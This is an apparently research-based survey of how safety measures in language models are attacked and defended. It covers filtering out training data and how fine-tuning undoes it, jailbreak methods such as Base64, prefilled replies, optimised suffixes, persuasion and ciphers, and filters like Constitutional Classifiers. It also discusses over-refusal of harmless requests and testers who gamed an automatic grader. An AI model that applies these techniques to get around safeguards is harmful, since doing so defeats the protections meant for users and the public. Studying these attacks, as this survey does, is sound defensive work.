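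Filtering has limits that more thorough filters won't fix. A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in front of it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, filtered models did well on the biology questions. Adding Circuit Breakers largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards survived fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. (Someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much, as they point out.)

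Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Some researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise documents to learn a laboratory technique but can be rude or obliging without any particular document. Rathi and Radford found no conflict between filtering facts and training refusals, at least with token filtering. After refusal training, a model that had never seen medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. A model trained with document filtering had trouble distinguishing medical questions from other questions.

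### Fine-tuning as a company's service

Several of these attacks are harder to carry out if the model's owner does the fine-tuning. In this arrangement, a customer uploads examples, and the owner trains and runs the model on its own computers.

| | Downloaded open-weight model | Company's fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The user chooses it freely | The company can screen it |
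| Training method | The user can retrain or edit any weight | The company sets the limits |
| Finished model | Nobody has to test it | The company can test it before the customer uses it |
| If misuse comes to light | Copies stay in circulation | The company can withdraw the model |

Screening the data is the weakest of these controls. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* describes earlier work in which innocuous-looking data passed fine-tuning platforms' checks, and Wang and colleagues' examples would pass a content filter too. However, their method uses the model's own probabilities to reword the questions, and a closed service may not reveal those. Mixing in ordinary data wouldn't reliably prevent the damage either. In most of their mixtures, a model trained on 1,000 reworded examples and up to 2,000 ordinary ones still failed to refuse at least 79% of harmful requests.

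Testing the finished model should work better, because a tester who sends harmful requests will immediately see if the model no longer refuses them. Testing could still miss a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted through OpenAI's service.

A company can also use defences that are too weak for open models. Hossain and colleagues tested an attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, which resembles what a customer might slip past a screening system. A defence called Booster, which they had tuned against this attack, cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Against a full-strength attack, every version they tried scored at least 0.82.

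### What does it cost to remove a safeguard?

Some researchers conclude from results like these that any safeguard trained into an open-weight model is temporary. The evidence supports this for refusals, which failed in every model in TamperBench, and a few dozen examples can be enough to remove them. The argument for data filtering is that it makes removal harder, and researchers mostly disagree about how much harder.

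The computation needed to undo these safeguards is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model, which has 3 billion weights. The researchers also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing time. At the processing speed they assume, fine-tuning on the 2 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment would take under a minute.

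O'Brien and colleagues accept that computation is a small obstacle for attackers, but expect getting the data to be a larger one. Their attack used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. An attacker without such a collection might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find an expert. This argument is reasonable when the data is specialised laboratory knowledge, but it doesn't apply to viral proteins, whose sequences are mostly public.

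Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether the filter in *Deep Ignorance* slows an attacker down at all. They rescaled some of the filtered model's weights, which changed how fast it learned but not its answers. After 293 training updates, the rescaled model correctly answered 69.3% of the biology questions it was training on, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model without rescaling. They conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once the effect of rescaling is taken into account.

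That conclusion seems too strong. On questions that weren't in the training set, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, so some of the gap remained, although with three runs each it could be partly due to chance. A model can also memorise the answers to its training questions without regaining the missing knowledge. The experiment does show that the number of training steps is a poor measure of security, because an attacker can easily change it.

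*Understanding AI from the Inside* identifies computation as the main limitation of filtering. The filter itself needs little, but the developer has to choose the forbidden subjects before pretraining, and adding one later would mean training the model again.

However difficult a safeguard is to remove, only one person has to do the work. Someone who restores knowledge that was filtered out of the training data can publish the new weights, and everyone else can download them for free. Filtering therefore protects best when few people have the data needed to restore that knowledge and those who have it don't share the resulting weights.

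## Why can crafted inputs still defeat a model's training?

Removing a safeguard requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. An ordinary customer of a closed model has neither, but can search for an input on which the safeguard fails. Researchers have three main, overlapping explanations for why such inputs exist.

### Helping and refusing compete

Developers train a model to continue text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, argue that an attacker can write a request in which refusing conflicts with the other two goals. One of their attacks added an instruction to begin the answer by cheerfully agreeing. That instruction is harmless in itself, and text that opens with agreement rarely goes on to refuse. The attack worked on 7 of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, compared with 2 when the required opening was a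 neutral greeting. Another attack, which ruled out the usual wording of refusals, worked on 8 requests, and on none when the researchers reversed its rules. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the specific instructions mattered.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for this competition inside a chat version of Llama 2. They switched off individual attention heads during a jailbreak, and labeled a head a safety head if the jailbreak then worked more often and a continuation head if it worked less often. They then multiplied the output of three heads by five. Amplifying safety heads cut the attack success rate from 16% to 4% on one set of requests, while amplifying continuation heads raised it to 64%.

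Changing the heads changed the behaviour, which is causal evidence. But Deng and colleagues had sorted the heads by a similar test, so the direction of the effect was expected. They also cut off answers after 32 tokens, which is too short to show whether the model gave any real help.

Other studies of models' internals found that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate. According to the summary in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026), pretrained models can already recognise harmful requests, and safety training links that recognition to refusal. Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal, and some make a harmful request look harmless to the model.

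### Refusal training covers less than the model can do

Pretraining text contains rare languages, code and odd formats that hardly ever appear in refusal training. A model may therefore understand a request written in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation. When they wrote harmful requests in Base64, a standard way of storing data as letters and digits, GPT-4 gave harmful answers 34% of the time. It was more vulnerable than the weaker GPT-3.5, which gave them only 3% of the time, mostly because it couldn't read the requests.

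Developers can close the gaps they know about. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, probably because it was specifically trained to, though for each of the 32 requests at least one other attack worked. Three years later, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested two newer Anthropic models with fixed disguises, including Base64, ciphers, split-up words and role-play. These disguises worked in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, and in 0.04% on Claude Fable 5.

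If broader training caused this drop, the drop supports the explanation and makes the problem look more fixable than it did in 2023, when Wei and colleagues suggested that jailbreaks might be inherent to existing training methods.

### The first few words carry too much weight

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, split the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ into two factors:

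$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_{\le k} \mid x) \times p(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer is the probability of the answer's first $k$ tokens times the probability of the rest given those tokens. Training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. The model then almost never starts the harmful answer, but it would probably finish it if the first tokens were already in place.

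Llama-2 without any refusal training gave harmful answers to 69% of requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with a short apology and refusal, that fell to 2%. They then started the safety-trained version's answers with the opening of a harmful answer, which succeeded 42% of the time with five tokens and 57% with 40. Anyone can write the start of a reply for an open-weight model, and some companies have let customers do so with their models.

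They then fine-tuned the model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through. The success rate with 40 supplied tokens fell from 57% to 4.5%. The success rate of an optimised attack that doesn't supply any part of the answer fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, so the first few words of the answer explain much of that attack's success but probably not all of it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that, between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training.

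Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but in the four open-weight models tested in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), this usually did not change whether the model refused. Switching reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70–97% of prompts, and no model became better both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. When the models did reason, the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. A simple classifier could predict refusal with up to 88% accuracy from a model's internal state at the first token of reasoning.

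Ri and colleagues point out that an early decision isn't necessarily a bad one, because many requests are clear from the start. *SoK* (2026) compared several models and found two reasoning models, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the hardest to jailbreak. Ri and colleagues' result casts doubt on the idea that visible reasoning made those models more resistant. They may have had better refusal training, with the visible reasoning adding little.

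### The objective behind optimised attacks

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, turned the weakness of the first few words into an optimisation problem. The attacker adds a string of tokens $s$ to a harmful request $x$ and chooses it to make a compliant opening $y^*$ as probable as possible:

$$\min_{s \in V^m} \; -\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log p(y^*_t \mid x, s, y^*_{<t})$$

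Here $V$ is the model's vocabulary, $m$ is the length of the added string and $H$ is the length of the opening. The formula doesn't include the harmful content itself. A request has many possible harmful answers, and aiming for one of them would tie the string to that request. Zou and colleagues wanted a single string that worked on many requests.

The gradient, which shows how to change each pixel of a picture, is accurate for small changes. The same method works on audio because sound samples are also numbers. Tokens, however, can't be changed slightly, only replaced, and the gradient is only a rough guide to the effect of a replacement. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a string of 20 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible strings, and 640,000 ways to change just one token.

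Zou and colleagues used the gradient to shortlist promising replacements at each position, ran the model on a random sample of them, kept the best and repeated. The resulting strings produced 99 of 100 harmful behaviours in Vicuna, an open-weight model. They also worked on models whose weights the researchers had never seen, up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude. The researchers suggest that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. More recent work cited in *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026) links such transfer to similarities in how models represent text internally.

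Those figures are now out of date, and the strings have two practical drawbacks for attackers. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites measurements showing that a language model assigns extremely low probability to nearly 90% of them, which makes them easy to detect. Randomly changing a tenth of the characters also cut their success rate to below 1%.

Later optimisers need less access to the model. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* describes a random search that needs only the probabilities of output tokens, which some services reveal. With prompts adapted to each model, it worked on every request against models up to GPT-4o. The attack in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) needs only text replies, because it gets the model to compare two candidate prompts. It succeeded at least 98% of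 the time, averaging 5 to 79 queries depending on the model. On GPT-4.1 mini it did better than a search for prompts that make the model's reply open compliantly, possibly because aiming for such an opening triggered the model's defences.

### What still works on recent models

Attacks that adjust to the model's replies remain the main problem. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 for resistance to attack. Claude 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 all scored about 95 or more against two kinds of fixed attack. When another language model rewrote the request after each refusal, they scored 96, 75, 38 and 20 respectively.

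Franco sent 7,826 harmful requests to three Anthropic models and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, in which a model tries and improves several rewordings | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

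Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst overall, though part of the gap may be because Franco used a newer attacking model against it. Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the attempts in the first two rows. Among attempts that got a reply, the tree search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%). Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's advantage against this attack came from refusing more readily. Not replying works well for preventing harm, but it is a drawback when the request is harmless, and Franco did not measure how often that happened.

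Persuasion works by giving a harmful request a respectable setting, such as research or staff training. The competition between helping and refusing helps explain this. A real researcher might also send exactly the same words, and the model can't check who is asking, so training on wording alone can't fully teach it to tell legitimate requests from harmful ones.

The first few words of a model's reply seem to determine less about the rest of it than they did in 2024. In about a fifth of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 that Franco read by hand, the reply began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing. Typically, the reply rejected the request's stated purpose and then provided the requested content anyway.

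*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found that more capable models lost less of their performance when jailbroken. Opus 4.6 lost very little under nearly all of them, although performance still tended to drop on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning. These results weaken some researchers' hope that a jailbreak would at least make the model less competent. Most of these jailbreaks don't get past the filters that now surround the models.

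### Attacks by optimisers, models and people

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 random combinations of 67 simple attack techniques, mostly from public sources, with 500 combinations chosen by experts. None of the attacks adjusted to the model's replies. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

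| Model, July 2026 | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | No attack found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | No attack found |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that breaking the two models that withstood the attacks would cost at least $14,000. After a thousand failures, the true success rate for random combinations could still be as high as about 0.3%, and adaptive attacks could do better. The experts mostly exploited the same weak areas that random search had found, but far more reliably. Their attacks were universal 12 times as often as random ones against Grok, and 26 times as often against Gemini.

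The main ways of finding an attack differ in what they require:

| Method | Access | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Weights of the target or of a similar model | Many runs of the model, but little human work |
| Search by queries | Replies, and for some methods token probabilities | Often fewer than 100 queries, plus a prompt adapted to the model |
| Another language model | Replies only | No expert, and usually one or two rounds when it succeeds |
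| People | Replies only | Skill and time |

*TAO-Attack* (2026) ranks optimisation above the other methods by success rate. That may hold for open-weight models, where the attacker can compute gradients, but the ranking doesn't show which method works best on a closed service. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a team of human testers eventually broke every frontier model it examined, including GPT-5, although doing so had become much harder. Language models are probably the biggest change for defenders, because they let people without expertise run adaptive attacks.

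### Images and sound as further routes in

Attackers have more kinds of input to choose from when a model accepts pictures or sound. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of attacks on such models, traces the attacks to the same competition between goals and the same gaps in training. A harmful request may appear as writing in a picture or as recorded speech. The model can process either, but its refusal training may have consisted mostly of typed text. Timm and colleagues include pictures of text among their 67 techniques.

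Attackers can also optimise the picture itself. The objective is almost the same as for text, except that the attacker changes a picture $z$ by an amount $\delta$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; -\log p(y^* \mid x, z + \delta)$$

A 512 by 512 pixel colour image contains 786,432 numbers, and a second of speech commonly contains 16,000. An attacker can adjust each number slightly, which avoids the main difficulty of searching over text, where a token can only be swapped for another token. Zou and colleagues mention earlier work on models that take images as input, in which targeting only the first token of the answer was often enough.

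A user who attacks a model this way doesn't need the picture to look normal, so $\delta$ can be as large as they like. Hiding the change matters only when somebody else supplies the picture and the user might notice. The attacker still needs gradients, either from the target or from a similar model, and a service that shrinks or compresses uploads may spoil a finely tuned pattern. Text in a picture survives such processing much better and requires no access to the weights.

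Once a model has converted an image into its internal format, the same layers process both the image and the text. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this shared processing to extend a jailbreak detector from text models to models that also read images. The detector tracks how a prompt's internal representation moves from near those of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. Its success with images suggests that at least some attacks look similar inside the model whether they arrive as text or images.

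### Forbidden pictures, video and speech

With an image, video or speech generator, the attacker wants the output itself. If $B$ is the set of forbidden outputs, the aim is to find an input $x$ that makes one of them likely:

$$\max_{x} \; \Pr_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,y \in B\,\right]$$

A pure image generator usually doesn't refuse requests. It draws whatever its training and the text lead it to draw, so a plain description can be enough to get a forbidden picture, as SD-3.5-large's low safety score in TrustGen showed. Its developer can leave pictures out of the training data, erase concepts from the model or put filters around it. Erasing a concept helps, but it works less well against an attacker, as Li and colleagues found when they erased guns.

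Gaps in training explain well why crafted inputs can defeat image generators, since a model that no longer responds to a concept's name may still respond to other descriptions of it. The explanation based on first words doesn't directly apply to diffusion models, because they refine the whole picture at once. If a language model rewrites the user's request before passing it to the generator, an attacker may also have to jailbreak the language model, to which all three explanations apply.

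The results for guns concern still images. Han, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* that developers often build video generators from image models, so some weaknesses may carry over. Video also needs its own tests, because frames that are acceptable individually can together show a forbidden act. In speech, the problem may be the voice. A sentence that is harmless in a generic synthetic voice can be fraud in an imitation of someone's daughter, and checking only the words would miss it.

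### Ordinary rephrasing

Wording can also change a model's behaviour when the user means no harm, as the misspellings in the TrustGen test showed. Zhang and colleagues describe how harmless questions containing alarming words, such as one about a bomb-shaped cake, can trigger refusals and detectors.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, argues that all these problems have one cause, which is that models are sensitive to small changes in their input. For a model that makes a fixed choice, such as a judge, Maloyan derives a limit on attacks confined to small changes:

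$$V \le 1 - R$$

Here $V$ is the model's vulnerability and $R$ is the expected probability that its decision stays the same when the input changes slightly. The limit depends on what the attacker does, because $R$ is an average over small changes rather than the worst case.

The single cause explains optimised strings best. It explains persuasion less well, because a persuasive request changes the meaning of the whole text and still works after paraphrasing. Gaps in training probably contribute to both ordinary failures and those caused by attacks, because a model is less reliable on wording unlike its training examples. The conflict between helping and refusing matters only when a request calls for refusal.

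The two kinds of variation can also interact. Pratap and colleagues used 100 publicly available jailbreaks, all in fluent language, to test open-weight models with a defence that randomly changes characters in the prompt. The defence had worked well against optimised strings, but its random typos made some of these jailbreaks more successful.

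## Do filters around the model stop what its training misses?

A company that runs its own model can supplement refusal training with filters, which are separate classifiers that check requests and replies and block those that look dangerous. Filters protect only models that a company runs as a service, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filters out.

A filter can act at three points between the request and the answer.

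| Filter | When it acts | What it examines | What may get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Before the model starts | The request and the conversation so far | A request in disguise |
| Internal classifier | While the model is working | The model's activations | An input optimised to produce normal-looking activations |
| Output filter | While the model writes, or afterwards | The reply | A reply in code |

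Most input and output filters are themselves language models, so they need extra computation. An internal classifier needs very little because the model has already computed the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each activation a learned weight and turns the total into a probability of harm at token $t$:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top a_t + b)$$

Here $a_t$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1.

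Simple filters often fail because they check for a property the attack doesn't have. Pratap and colleagues tested a filter that flags statistically improbable text, and it caught none of their fluent jailbreaks in 3,000 trials. A monitor that adds up suspicion over a conversation missed 87.9% of successful jailbreaks, because splitting a request over several turns can make each turn look harmless.

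Widely used filters do better, but unevenly. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran known jailbreaks against three older models. OpenAI's moderation service detected 33–40% of them and Meta's Llama Guard 4 detected about 70%. Llama Guard caught every request written in Base64, while OpenAI's service caught none. Chang and colleagues' system, which collects published jailbreaks and compares new prompts with them, detected over 93%. That figure probably overstates its performance, since the test also used published jailbreaks. The system caught only 70–77% of attacks from one method in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt.

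Attackers also succeed more often when they can retry. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, added safety instructions to every request and had the model re-read its reply in a fresh context. On a small open-weight model, this defence cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 34.0% to 9.7%. With ten tries per request, an attacker succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 74.3% without the defence. The defence also raised the refusal rate for harmless questions that resemble harmful ones from 9.6% to 19.6%.

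Internal classifiers can fail almost completely if the attacker can see them. Zhang and colleagues gave an attacker the model's weights and the detector, and optimised prompts against both. The detection rate of HiddenDetect, an existing detector, fell to nearly zero, but their own detector still caught 85% of the attacks on one model. Customers of a closed service don't have this access, so the result matters most for detectors that a company publishes or that run on open models.

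### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For example, it lists obtaining restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless.

A language model without refusal training wrote requests for each category, followed by harmful and harmless replies. Another model removed any accidental refusals. The researchers then translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks and mixed in ordinary harmless requests. They fine-tuned two language models on this data, one to filter inputs and the other to filter outputs. To cover a new danger, a developer can change the rules and generate new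 examples.

The output filter estimates at every token whether the complete reply will turn out to be harmful, and stops the reply if the estimate is too high. The user may already have read the earlier text, so a later drop in the estimate can't undo a decision to stop. The later part of training therefore used the highest estimate so far:

$$p_t = \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

where $z_\tau$ is the filter's raw score at token $\tau$.

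Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all requests in a subject. The targets were ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the top reward was $15,000. No submission got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Several of the best submissions exploited the automatic grading, for instance by eliciting very long replies that happened to mention enough of the expected terms.

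Sharma and colleagues acknowledge a big weakness in this result. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too high a rate for a commercial chatbot.

Filters can stop many of the attacks that training misses. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the testers' prompts against different versions of the system. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model without refusal training and 14% for a model with it. Adding the input filter reduced the rate to 2%, and adding both filters reduced it to 0.5%.

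A second version covered only chemical weapons, and used smaller filters and a longer list of harmless topics. It cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, which is too few to rule out chance. It also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

People then broke a system of this kind. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, describes a public contest that February with eight questions about chemical weapons. The filters held for five days. By the end of the seventh, four of the 339 participants had answers to all eight questions, and one had used a universal jailbreak. Participants could check their answers with an automatic grader, which a real attacker wouldn't have, and Anthropic chose not to update the filters during the contest. But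 participants succeeded with familiar methods such as ciphers, role-play and harmless code words for chemicals.

### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds for the second version to allow up to 0.5% extra false alarms on one collection of real conversations. Harmful requests may be much rarer than that, so false alarms could outnumber them.

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags about 50,000 harmless requests. The share of flagged requests that are harmful is therefore

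$$\frac{95}{95 + 50{,}000} \approx 0.2\%$$

A perfect detection rate would hardly change this, because it would catch only five more harmful requests. Reducing false alarms matters far more. The table shows some ways to do that, with invented but plausible figures.

| Method | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 95 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
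| Higher threshold | 80 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| Second check on everything flagged | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Filter used only on the riskiest 1% of topics | 95 | 500 | 16% |

A higher threshold lets more harmful requests through. The second check in the table catches 95% of the harmful requests that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, but it will do worse if it makes the same mistakes as the first filter. People reviewing the original filter's flags at a minute per request would need over 800 hours, and they would usually be too late to help a user whose harmless request the filter had already blocked.

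In the table, limiting the filter to chosen topics works because all 100 harmful requests fall within those topics, where one request in 1,000 is harmful. In practice, the false-alarm rate would probably be higher within those topics. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters caused more unnecessary refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic. A narrow filter also doesn't catch other kinds of harm.

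### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from two weaknesses in the first system. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text for the model to reassemble. An attacker could also get a reply in code words, which the output filter could miss because it never saw the question. Both tricks make the model's task harder, and two attacks of this sort cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find versions that reduced accuracy less.

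They replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which judges the reply together with the request. This took 50% more computation, so they added a first stage that needs less. In the final system, a linear probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate language-model classifier. The final score combines the two. For an open model with 27 billion weights, they calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. The probe also tends to make different mistakes from the separate classifier, so the combination works better than either alone.

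Paid testers attacked each version. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Computation, relative to old system | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two language-model stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
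| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The new system clearly saves computation, but its gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the old system's rate they would have found about four, so the difference could be partly luck. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the old system refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of that improvement doesn't seem to come from the new design. Even at 0.05%, if one request in 100,000 is harmful, at most 2% of refused requests are harmful.

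A lightweight first stage can also let attacks through. Bayoumi and colleagues used a classifier in an early version of their defence to decide which requests needed protection. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk with a first stage that flags far more than the system finally blocks.

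Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with two language-model stages, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Testers also found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of testing the final version. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the paid programme had missed one in the previous version.

### How long does a universal jailbreak take?

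The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests companies' safeguards by trying to break them. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the institute and its US counterpart attacked several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found universal jailbreaks and ways to evade the filters with ciphers. Anthropic responded by changing the design and repairing particular filters.

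UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. It also compares two leading systems released six months apart on questions about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first, using a publicly known weakness. The second took over 7 hours and required a new attack. This is a fortyfold increase in time, but the comparison covers only two systems.

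The increase also doesn't apply to every subject. According to Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, getting a model to help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. UK AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributes differences in resistance mostly to how much work companies put into their defences. A more capable model may even be easier to attack if it can use a language or code that a weaker filter can't interpret.

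When the institute tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, the company gave it prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the safety monitors' written reasoning, and could switch off individual protections. A criminal without such access would probably take much longer than the times above to find the same attack. But once somebody publishes it, everyone else can use it in minutes, as the 10-minute result shows.

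UK AISI has continued to break newer systems. In February 2026, it announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

OpenAI says it then strengthened its filters for GPT-5.6, partly by adding classifiers that read the model's activations. The institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before the release, some within hours, according to Penligent, a security vendor citing OpenAI's documentation. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. A version of the same model,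 GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models that withstood the attacks in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Both results can be true because a model can withstand one set of attacks and still be vulnerable to another.

### Filters for hacking requests

Filters are harder to tune for hacking than for chemical weapons, because security professionals and criminals make much the same requests and the text doesn't show who is asking. Anthropic chose to block many of these requests for its Claude Fable 5 model until it has better ways to give known professionals access.

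The filters seem to work fairly well. SC Media reports that Anthropic's automated attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time on Fable 5, compared with 56.6% on Claude Opus 4.8. In a public contest with about 100,000 attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, though two jailbreaks worked on particular tasks.

The filters also raise many false alarms. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimates that about 5% of ordinary queries trigger Fable 5's filters for hacking, biology and AI research. Anthropic says it passes flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8, so the user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. Thezvi argues that users are still better off, because Anthropic would not have released the stronger model without such filters. That is reasonable for most people, but less so for a security researcher whose work constantly triggers the filter. Anthropic reduced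 the false alarms in the later Fable 5.1 but still accepted some blocking of harmless work.

Training is still necessary even as filters improve. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training methods for the improvement.

### Pictures, video and speech

Image filters often check the finished picture because a partly generated image can't be read the way partly generated text can. The advantage of checking the result is that the wording of the prompt no longer matters. Someone who tricks an image generator into drawing a forbidden scene still has to get that scene past the filter, and a disguise that hides it from the filter may also spoil it for the viewer.

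However, a picture filter is an image classifier, and researchers have known since 2013 that small changes to an image can fool these classifiers. This attack is harder for someone who can only type prompts, because they have little control over individual pixels. The filter released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 also had a narrow scope. It checked for sexual content but not violence, and people who ran the model themselves could switch it off.

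A filter that checks every frame of a ten-second video at 24 frames per second makes 240 decisions. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless frames, independently of each other, it would flag at least one frame in 21% of harmless clips. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike. Checking one frame per second would reduce both computation and false alarms, but could miss something brief.

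A speech service can run a text filter on the script before generating any sound, or transcribe the finished recording and check the transcript. A second filter can look for imitations by comparing the voice with those of people who need protection, but the comparison doesn't show whether the person imitated gave permission, so the service has to check that separately.

The success rates for Anthropic's filters come from tests on text answers, so they don't apply to any of these. UK AISI's trends report also concentrates on language models. The institute has begun to work on other media. It lists a December 2025 post on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and a February 2026 partnership with the speech company ElevenLabs on voice security.

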